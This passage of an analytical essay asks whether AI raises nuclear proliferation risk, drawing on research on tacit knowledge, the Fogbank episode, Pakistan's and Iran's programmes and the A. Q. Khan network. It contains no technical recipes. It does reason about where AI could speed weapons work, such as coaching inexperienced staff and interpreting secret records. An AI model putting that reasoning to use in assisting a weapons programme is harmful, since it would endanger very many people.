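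How much the lack of test data matters depends on how much certainty an actor needs. A government that wants to deter an enemy has to convince its own armed forces, and perhaps the enemy, that its weapon works. It can do this with a test, but the test would reveal the weapon to the world. Terrorists might settle for a device they cannot be sure of, so the lack of test data would be less of an obstacle for them, but they would still lack the nuclear material.

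Operators of a plant that makes fissile material can check their work by measuring what the plant produces. This is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require anyone else's secrets. Keeping weapons test data secret does nothing to stop AI from helping them interpret the measurements. The limit on what AI can verify is therefore firmer for weapon design than for the production of fissile material.

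### Tacit knowledge

The best-known evidence that written instructions may not be enough comes from attempts to build lasers. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was not secret, and the people copying it were professional scientists with good equipment. Collins reported in a 1974 paper that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had spent time in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had not built one was not enough, and some people failed even after contact with someone who had.

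The people who had a working laser did not always know which of their steps mattered, so they could not have written them all down. They were also sometimes unwilling to, since the laboratories were competitors. Collins studied one device and a small number of laboratories, so his finding may not apply equally to other technologies. But a laser that fits in one room is far simpler than a weapons programme.

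In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a crucial part of the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is tacit, held by people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, they argued, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention.

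They set out some of the evidence for a general audience in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. Even with some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to copy the American bomb, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

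These delays have more than one explanation. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. It is hard to say how many of the four years were due to missing skill and how many to missing plants. The British delay is more puzzling, because people are supposed to carry tacit knowledge with them, and Britain had some of the people who had it. Perhaps too few of them had come home to cover a task that had needed thousands. Or perhaps the constraint was money and industry, in which case the British delay instead supports the argument that materials are the obstacle.

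Their interviews with weapons designers are more direct evidence. In the 1990s, the American laboratories ran simulation programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful supercomputers, yet designers at both Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that human judgement was still necessary. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired. But designers have an interest in being irreplaceable, and computers and AI have changed enormously since then, so their testimony does not establish a permanent limit.

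MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger obstacle to a reliable arsenal than to a single crude weapon.

#### Fogbank

The refurbishment of the W76 warhead shows what can happen when a weapons state loses some of this knowledge. NNSA had thought of replacing a material called Fogbank, which US plants had made in the 1980s. Almost everything else about it is secret. According to GAO, NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank by 2000. The agency had kept few records of the process, nearly all the expert staff had retired or left, and the production facilities had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant.

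NNSA recognised all this at the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to give staff two years to relearn the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop the substitute as a fallback. None of this went as planned. The new plant opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic, the contractor and the agency disagreed over safety rules, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction. NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons in 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute in 2000 and returned to it only in 2007, when it could not produce usable Fogbank. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

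The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and arrived a year later. GAO put the cost of the problems at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready when there were no warheads to assemble.

People often cite Fogbank as proof that knowledge of nuclear weapons can disappear. *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, disputes that reading. The Center, an advocacy group in Washington, was answering commentators who used the episode to argue for more spending on the weapons complex. It argued that poor planning and bad management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the loss of trained staff, and pointed out that NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The auditors' account largely supports this.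 They noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's.

The episode is still evidence that tacit knowledge matters, since the agency would not have needed two years of practice if the records had been enough. But it also shows that a capable organisation can recover what it lost, in this case within years rather than decades. A new weapons state would have no veterans, old records or pilot plant, but it also would not need to reproduce one particular American material to an exact standard.

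#### Could AI be the coach?

People who worry about AI reply that it has made tacit knowledge easier to pass on. Allison and Herzog suggest that language models could lower this barrier by guiding less experienced staff through unfamiliar work. In their worst case, the leading systems might rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. A model can answer questions at any hour, prompt users for details of a failed attempt, and suggest likely causes. The laser builders Collins studied needed a person to do this, and often had to travel to another laboratory to find one.

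Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down, or because experienced people didn't realise that a beginner would need it. An AI model trained on accounts of thousands of similar problems in other industries could recover a good deal of this knowledge by asking the right questions. It would do less well where the important details are specific to nuclear weapons work, because the people who learned them mostly never published them.

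Manual skill is harder for AI to supply. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. A coach makes learning to ride faster, but the learner still has to practise, and the same is true of people who work with dangerous materials or delicate machines. Practice also uses up time and equipment, and a programme short of fissile material has little to spare for mistakes. AI could reduce the number of failed attempts but not eliminate them.

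A programme also depends on its organisation. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, opens with an incomplete list of what a country needs to become a nuclear state. Besides fissile material and physicists, the list includes chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, and institutions able to build and manage a large construction project. A chatbot can sometimes stand in for some of the specialists, but it cannot replace the institutions.

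Allison and Herzog discuss a related objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have before when the equipment was complex, the skills were tacit and the institutions were weak. They answer that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations.

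The comparison helps their case less than they think. The Ukrainian hobbyists had spent years flying drones, so they brought the army the manual skill it needed. People who are good at using AI bring a programme skill with AI, which should be a real help with calculation, planning, reading and training new staff, but is not experience of running a nuclear plant. Their answer is stronger on speed. Earlier technologies reached weapons programmes slowly because someone had to buy, install and maintain machines, while a new AI model can be in use within days of its release.

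AI could also help managers plan, and many programmes have needed better plans, but having a plan was not enough in the case of Fogbank. NNSA identified the risk seven years before the deadline, and auditors thought that its strategy, if carried out, might have avoided the delay and extra cost. Instead, the agency moved the money, opened the plant late and left the dispute over safety rules with people who could not settle it.

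## What did Pakistan need that it could not get from published work?

When Pakistan decided to build a bomb in 1972, it had an atomic energy commission with trained scientists and leaders who were willing to pay, but no retired weapon designers to consult and no old plant to reopen. The principle of the gas centrifuge was already in the open literature. Pakistan still used stolen designs and foreign equipment, and probably had help from China. Its program is therefore a good test of both arguments for the claim that AI adds no risk.

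"Khan" below refers to A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist. Munir Ahmad Khan ran the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991, and Feroz Khan is a retired brigadier who wrote a history of the programme.

### From the Netherlands to Kahuta

Pakistan's leaders considered a bomb through the 1950s and 1960s without committing to one. Carnegie Endowment's *Eating Grass* (2012), a summary of a talk on Feroz Khan's book of that name, calls this period the reluctant phase. It ended with the 1971 war, in which India defeated Pakistan and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* records that in 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the country's new leader, gathered its top scientists at Multan and ordered them to build an atomic bomb. Pakistan's atomic energy commission first pursued plutonium, then added uranium enrichment after India's nuclear test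 in May 1974.

Khan had lived in Europe since 1961. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he started work in May 1972 for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power reactors. Within a week he had visited Urenco's enrichment plant in the Netherlands, the first of many visits his employers allowed even though he had no official clearance. In September 1974 he wrote to Bhutto offering his services. Later that year the Dutch partner in Urenco asked him to translate documents on more advanced German centrifuges, and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days.

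Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost from the start because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his job. In October 1975 his employer moved him away from enrichment. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied designs and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied the industry. He soon quarrelled with the commission, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organisation, which built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

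The dates in Laufer's chronology give these rough lengths for each phase:

| Phase | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Khan works for the Dutch contractor | May 1972 to December 1975 | 3½ years |
| Khan's organisation starts work and first enriches uranium | July 1976 to April 1978 | under 2 years |
| Kahuta makes enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon | April 1978 to mid-1980s | about 7 years |
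| Pakistan carries out its first nuclear tests | mid-1980s to May 1998 | about 13 years |

We can learn little about technical difficulty from the last phase of Pakistan's program. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan as an ally and waived its nuclear sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. Pakistan tested only after India carried out new tests in May 1998.

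In the third phase, making enough material for a bomb took Pakistan far longer than getting the first centrifuges to work, even with stolen designs, an experienced engineer and foreign equipment. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) describes a 1982 American estimate that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, and as many plutonium ones. Burr judges that it barely had one weapon in 1987, and none that an aircraft could really deliver until 1995. He concludes that the programme was less efficient than the analysts had assumed.

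### What came from abroad

The evidence that Khan stole documents is strong, although no conviction stands. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not renew the charges, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken to Pakistan. The Pakistani authorities denied a 1982 *Newsweek* story that mentioned the theft. But even Mansoor Ahmed, a historian of the programme who thinks Khan's importance has been exaggerated, accepts that Khan brought useful information from Urenco.

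Khan also brought his own experience. It was more limited than that of the laser builders in Harry Collins's study, since he was a metallurgist at a contractor and had not designed the centrifuges. But unlike a reader of journal papers, he had seen a working plant many times and could question the people who ran it. Other Pakistani scientists also had foreign experience. Munir Khan had been a senior official at the IAEA, though that job would not have taught him to build a centrifuge.

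The third kind of help was equipment. Pakistan began buying parts for its enrichment programme in Europe in August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands. It also sought help abroad with weapon parts. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes a meeting at which Vernon Walters, an American envoy, told President Zia ul-Haq that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" of this. Zia said the information must be true, then denied everything. Buying equipment was not always a crime. Fitzpatrick (2007) edited a study of the trade for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to the US Congress on that study, he said that much of what people call the nuclear black market exploited loopholes in export rules and was not explicitly illegal.

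#### China

The most serious allegation is that China gave Pakistan a weapon design and the uranium for it. In 1983, State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan with fissile material production and possibly with weapon design, according to the National Security Archive (2004). The CIA had no hard evidence of such help in 1979, but an intelligence estimate from January 1983 raised the possibility that China had provided "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information". Both documents are heavily censored. After Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, American and British officials found Chinese-language material among the weapon design documents it had obtained from Pakistan.

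*Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes* (Smith and Warrick, 2009) describes papers in which Khan claimed that in 1982 a Pakistani military aircraft brought home from China enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, along with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. He wrote that Pakistan gave China enrichment technology in return. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Ploughshares that he knew of no other case in which a nuclear weapon state had given highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

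China has always denied helping any country to get nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's foreign ministry called the 2009 report "baseless", as Democracy Now! noted at the time. Khan was under house arrest when the report appeared, after his government had blamed him alone for selling nuclear technology, so he had an obvious motive to show that such deals were state policy. But American officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known of the uranium transfer for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) states without qualification that China assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. China therefore almost certainly gave some help, which probably included a weapon design. The uranium transfer is less certain, because the public evidence for it is mainly Khan's word and remarks by unnamed officials.

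Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan* quotes the 1983 estimate by American analysts. They thought Pakistan could develop a weapon without Chinese help, but that Chinese design and test data "might be crucial" to its confidence in a weapon it had not tested. A team like Livermore's might have given Pakistan a design, but not the test results to verify it.

### Did Pakistan need the theft?

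In Pakistan, Khan became famous as the father of the bomb. Ahmed argues in *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022) that Khan largely invented this story, and that direct access to Bhutto helped him spread it. According to Ahmed, the atomic energy commission had already settled on centrifuges as the most promising method before Khan wrote to Bhutto. Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, ten months before Khan came home, and the commission ran its own purchasing operation in Europe. The book's new documents include a letter that Khan wrote to Munir Khan about the state of the centrifuge project in June 1976, a month before taking it over.

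Ahmed drew on Munir Khan's private papers and on interviews, so his account may favour the commission in its long rivalry with A. Q. Khan. Feroz Khan's *Eating Grass* may have a different bias. He served in the army for 32 years and worked for the body that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and President Pervez Musharraf approved his interviews with retired scientists, according to a review of the book. *Eating Grass* presents the bomb as a national achievement against great obstacles and argues that foreign opposition strengthened the country's resolve. Both authors had access to people Western researchers could not easily interview, and both give Pakistani scientists more credit than accounts that focus on A. Q. Khan's theft. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, thought the list of suppliers may have mattered more than the stolen designs.

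Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, provides the best evidence that a government could develop centrifuges without stolen designs. He examined the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and interviewed former technical directors, including some from Pakistan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. By his count, 14 countries obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research and development programme remains difficult, and this seems to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq.

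If Kemp is right, Pakistan probably could have built centrifuges without Khan's documents. This gives only limited support to the "already public" argument, because the countries Kemp studied had engineers who could design a machine, build it and improve it when it failed. Their success shows that a competent team can work out what the open literature leaves out, not that the literature is complete. Discussing Kemp's article in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins agreed that export controls are porous. He added that American experts had disagreed about the value of controlling technology since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle the question.

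Ahmed and the Acronym Institute disagree about how much the stolen information mattered, but they largely agree about how it helped. In Ahmed's account, it gave Pakistan confidence and a list of the materials and equipment it needed. The scientists learned which approach already worked in a commercial plant, so they had less to check themselves, and they did not have to work out from scattered sources what to buy. Khan's papers therefore helped with verification and synthesis as well as supplying secrets.

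The time saved by the theft may also have mattered because supplier countries began to restrict nuclear exports after India's test. Munir Khan saw that the opportunity to buy was closing, and in 1975 he ordered his staff to stockpile everything the project needed within two years. If Pakistan had spent those years working out its own design, it would have had to buy what it needed later, under tighter rules. Nobody can say how long the delay would have been, or whether Pakistan would have persisted. The theft could therefore have added considerable risk even if it only saved time.

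The history is also mixed evidence for the argument that materials are the obstacle. According to the Wilson Center, US intelligence thought by 1981 that Pakistan could probably make a workable device but would not have the fissile material until 1983 at the earliest. That fits the argument's first premise. But Pakistan struggled to make the material partly because it lacked knowledge, or it would have had little use for Khan's papers. And if China did supply uranium for two bombs in 1982, Pakistan had the material about five years before Burr credits it with a single weapon. This is weak evidence that weaponisation caused the delay, because Pakistan may have chosen not to use that uranium.

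An AI system trained on the open literature could not have given Pakistan the Urenco designs, the equipment or Chinese test data. It might have helped Munir Khan's engineers train staff and develop their own centrifuge sooner. It would probably have helped less than A. Q. Khan did, but in the same way, by saving time for people who already had money, government support and scientists who could judge the advice.

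### From buyer to seller

Khan created his purchasing ring in the 1970s to supply Kahuta. Laufer writes that Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed in the mid-1980s. His laboratory was also moving to a better centrifuge, which left him with older ones he no longer needed. He sold the surplus through many of the same contacts he had used for buying. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. Over the next two decades the Khan network supplied Iran and Libya and, by most accounts, North Korea.

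Fitzpatrick told Congress that Khan's network was unique in offering nearly everything a customer needed to produce highly enriched uranium. Its customers were governments that could have sent their scientists to any university library, but they still paid Khan for detailed designs, equipment and expertise.

Foreign governments had known about Khan himself for decades. Mian (2007) recalls in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* that the *Washington Post* named him in 1979 as the engineer who had left the Netherlands with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him. Musharraf's government forced him out of his laboratory in March 2001, and Musharraf later said suspicions about Khan's nuclear dealings had been a critical factor.

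Khan's transfers were exposed in October 2003, when the authorities intercepted a German cargo ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December and began to tell the IAEA what it had bought. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television to initiating the transfers, which he called an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards but kept him under house arrest.

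Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted without its knowledge, but Laufer gives reasons to doubt this. Military officers from the laboratory travelled with Khan to North Korea, and in 1999 the government published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale. Khan claimed that a former army chief knew enrichment help was being exchanged for missile technology, which the former chief denied. None of this proves that the government approved the sales, and officials may have known about some deals and not others.

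By 2007, only a handful of the roughly 40 people publicly identified as Khan's associates were in prison. Investigators were confident that none of the 40 was still in the business, but less sure about associates they had not identified. Fitzpatrick also warned that Khan had significantly lowered the technical barriers to nuclear weapons by putting designs on computer disks. Those designs are not in the open literature, so a government that obtained a copy starts with more knowledge than one that has only published work. Outsiders may not know which governments have a copy.

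## Why did Iran's programme take so long after it had bought the designs?

Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 from what became known as the Khan network. By its own account, it did not test the machines successfully until the end of the 1990s, and it had no large enrichment plant working until 2007. Khan's organisation in Pakistan had enriched uranium in under two years using designs of the same origin.

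Most of what outsiders know about Iran's early work comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), a report to the agency's board on Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). IAEA staff interviewed Iranian officials and members of the network, and checked their accounts against documents and purchasing records. Much of the information still comes from Iran, which had reasons to describe its project as small and civilian. The IAEA found most of Iran's account consistent with other information, but declined to judge the original purpose of parts of the programme.

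### From drawings to a plant

Iran says it went to the black market because nobody would sell it the technology openly. Its contracts with Western companies, worth about $10 billion, had lapsed after the 1979 revolution. When it revived its nuclear plans in the mid-1980s, it got little from abroad except uranium conversion technology from China. In February 1987 the head of its atomic energy organisation asked the prime minister to approve the centrifuge purchase and keep it confidential. The prime minister agreed within a week.

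According to Iran, the sellers delivered only some parts of two dismantled centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. Iran said three researchers worked on the project for the next six years, with no help from universities, and did not ask the sellers for advice when they ran into problems. Like the unsuccessful laser builders in Harry Collins's study, they worked from written instructions without outside help. The IAEA called this part of Iran's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a weaker endorsement than it gave other parts.

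Iran made a second deal with the network after 1993. Iran says the network approached it, but the IAEA could not confirm this. The network delivered the equipment between 1994 and 1996, and Libya had originally ordered most of it. Khan's laboratory was getting rid of older machines at the time, and the parts Iran received were poor. To make up for this, the network gave Iran drawings of a more advanced centrifuge in 1996.

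Iran was still struggling to make parts and reliable centrifuges in 1999. It had put few people on the project until 1997, and a university joined around 1998. After successful tests, it decided to build a plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group revealed in 2002. Iran largely suspended enrichment from late 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in early 2006. In November 2007 inspectors confirmed that it had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz and fed uranium into all of them, though the plant was processing less than its design allowed.

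### Weighing the causes

The 1996 drawings are the clearest evidence that designs were not enough. Iran did no work on them until 2002, and past and present managers of its atomic energy organisation told the IAEA that Iran had lacked the technical and scientific ability to master centrifuge manufacturing. They had a motive to deny earlier work, since it would have been another activity that Iran had failed to declare. But the agency found no credible purchasing records that pointed to earlier work, so their explanation is probably right.

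Lack of skill is harder to separate from lack of effort. Iran was not trying very hard when it assigned three people to the project, and it was at war with Iraq until 1988. The slow first decade is therefore weak evidence of how long a determined Iranian government would have taken. Scott Kemp found that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with few people and modest means, which also suggests that poor organisation and low priority held Iran back more than the difficulty of the machine did.

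Poor parts delayed the programme further because they made failures harder to diagnose. When a machine failed, Iran's researchers had to work out whether the fault lay in the part, the drawing or the assembly. They had little experience to guide them, whereas Pakistan had Khan, who had seen a working plant.

Sanctions and export controls explain why Iran bought from smugglers in the first place. They also had some effect later, when foreign suppliers cancelled orders for a large number of parts from a private company that Iran had hired in 2002 to develop the advanced centrifuge. But the UN did not impose sanctions until December 2006, when the programme had been running for almost twenty years.

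Most of the sabotage also came too late to explain the delay. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Journalists have reported that intelligence services tampered with some parts Iran bought earlier, but the public evidence does not show how much this delayed the programme.

The suspension of 2003 to 2006 was a political choice and delayed the programme by around two years. The IAEA's chronology does not rank the causes. Based on its evidence, inexperience, a tiny staff and bad parts probably account for most of the first twelve years, and diplomacy and plant construction for most of the rest. This fits Alexander Montgomery's argument that states with weak institutions struggle to absorb nuclear technology even after buying it.

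Nobody can know whether AI would have shortened those first twelve years, but the three researchers were close to the kind of user it should help most. They had detailed documents and too few colleagues. A good AI system could have explained the drawings, suggested reasons for a failure and helped train new staff. It could not have made the parts or persuaded the government to care more about the project, but it might have made the government's lack of interest matter less by helping a small team achieve more.

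### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

In late 2007, as Iran was making progress in enrichment, American intelligence agencies published a new estimate. They concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and was less determined to get the bomb than they had thought in 2005 (Wilson, 2007, *Iran masters Uranium Enrichment*).

The IAEA reached a similar view eight years later. Iran had just agreed with six countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, and the agency had to finish its investigation of past weapons work by the end of 2015. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contains these conclusions:

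- Before the end of 2003, Iran made a coordinated effort on a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device.
- Some activities continued after 2003, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009.
- The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities.
- The agency found no credible information that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work.

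Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, said the report confirmed that the programme was peaceful, according to RFE/RL. His claim is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion. The Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* praised the IAEA's work but noted that it had faced a deadline and limited Iranian cooperation.

More evidence came in January 2018, when Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, took about half a ton of files from a warehouse in Iran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them to the press on 30 April. The material consisted of some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, according to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019). Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the whole archive.

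The Israeli government invited Arnold, Bunn and their colleagues, a team from Harvard, to examine a selection of the files. They concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to manufacture nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test, and that the work had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. Iran had also received help from quite a few foreign scientists and had access to several foreign weapon designs. But Tobey and Bunn (2019) acknowledge in *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents* that the team could not tell what Iran had planned since late 2003, when the government ordered a halt to most of the programme.

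People disagreed about what the archive added. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, said the documents were authentic but left it to lawyers to say whether Iran had broken the 2015 agreement. Iranian officials dismissed the files as fakes. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the agreement, argues that the archive contradicts long-held assumptions, including the American judgement that Iran abandoned its organised programme in 2003. The Arms Control Association, which supported the agreement, thought the archive confirmed what American intelligence and the IAEA had already concluded, that Iran abandoned the organised programme that year but some activities continued. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that some experts saw nothing new in the archive.

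Both sides accept that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 and that some work went on afterwards. They differ mainly over whether the later work amounted to a programme. The Harvard team's finding about technical progress matters more, because it suggests that Iran got further than the IAEA believed in 2015. The finding rests on files that Israel chose to show the team, though according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Israelis said they had taken a representative sample.

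Iran had foreign designs and foreign advisers but still had no weapon when the organised work stopped. In 2003 it had no fissile material to put in a weapon, since Natanz was years from large-scale operation, and the government then chose to stop. The lack of a weapon therefore doesn't show that weaponisation was too difficult for Iran. This history gives some support to the argument that materials are the obstacle, but mostly it shows that a programme can end for reasons that have little to do with either materials or knowledge.

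### The strikes and the missing uranium

The 2015 agreement limited Iran to uranium with at most 3.67% uranium-235. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, and Iran later dropped the limits one by one. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons.

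On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards obligations, over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, agreed to new inspection arrangements in Cairo in September, and cancelled them in November.

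On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked again. This war was much longer. Iran responded with missiles and drones and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April.

A memorandum followed in mid-June. Officials who read a draft to journalists said it would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two sides still had to negotiate the final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the IAEA's November report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran's government said later that month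 that Washington had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The sixty days set aside for negotiation ended on 17 August without a final agreement.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The table below combines figures from the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), with accounts of its November report in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

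| Item | Last information inspectors had | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg, estimated for 13 June 2025 | Amount and location unknown |
| Less enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kg, estimated for the same date | Amount and location unknown |
| Three known enrichment plants | Regular inspections until June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged, no access since |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected, exact location unknown |
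| Centrifuge workshops | Access until February 2021 | Number of centrifuges unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Regular inspections | Visited in September and October 2026 |

In its November report the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, which is not a finding that it had. Iran denies that it wants a bomb and argues that it does not have to accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but the pictures can't show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

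No nuclear agreement was in force in early December 2026. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and give up enrichment, while Tehran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. On 5 December Araghchi, by then foreign minister, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). The same day, Carrión's *Guterres propone permitir a Irán enriquecer uranio* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had suggested letting Iran enrich uranium in exchange for reopening the strait.

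### Can anyone bomb knowledge?

People who doubt that the strikes can end Iran's programme often say that knowledge cannot be bombed. The IAEA's assessment of the programme is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Reuters (2026) reported in June that the agency had made no major changes to the assessment after three months of war, but inspectors had seen almost nothing in that time, so the lack of change mainly reflects a lack of information.

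Iran's programme had three researchers in 1987. By 2025 it had a large workforce that had run centrifuges for nearly two decades, and workshops that could make the parts. Israel killed a number of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025, and assassins had killed several before that, but most of the people who know how to run an enrichment plant are still alive. If Iran started again, it should therefore progress much faster than it did the first time.

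The saying is still too simple, because skill fades if people stop practising. One weapons state lost the ability to make a material, Fogbank, within a couple of decades. Air strikes don't erase what engineers know, but they can destroy the places where engineers keep up their skills and train successors. The loss of skill over eighteen months is probably small, but it may be much larger for weaponisation, because the organised effort ended in 2003 and its specialists have had more than twenty years to retire, die or forget.

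The IAEA's reports and the news accounts concern inspections and diplomacy, so what AI could do for Iran can only be inferred. If language models can coach inexperienced staff, as Allison and Herzog suggest, they would be useful to a programme that had lost some of its experts. AI would probably add little to enrichment, where many experienced people remain. It could help more with the older weapons work by interpreting its records for staff who had never met the people who wrote them.

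A government can give an AI system its own secret papers and ask questions about them. The "already public" argument does not account for this use, because its second premise is that an AI system can only repeat the open literature. Iran's archive filled a warehouse, and even if Israel took a fifth of it, the rest may still exist. Records leave out much of what their writers knew, and AI could not supply test data that Iran never had, but surviving veterans could fill some of the gaps. With their help, new staff might become useful in months instead of years.

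AI could not dig out buried uranium, rebuild a plant or hide it from satellites. These tasks are probably Iran's main obstacles now, along with the political decision to build a weapon, an option the war may have made more attractive. But if Iran still has its 60% uranium, it has already done most of the enrichment a weapon requires. Any time AI saved on the remaining steps would then matter more than it would have in 1987, because inspectors are no longer there to notice those steps.

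## What does North Korea show about building from published designs?

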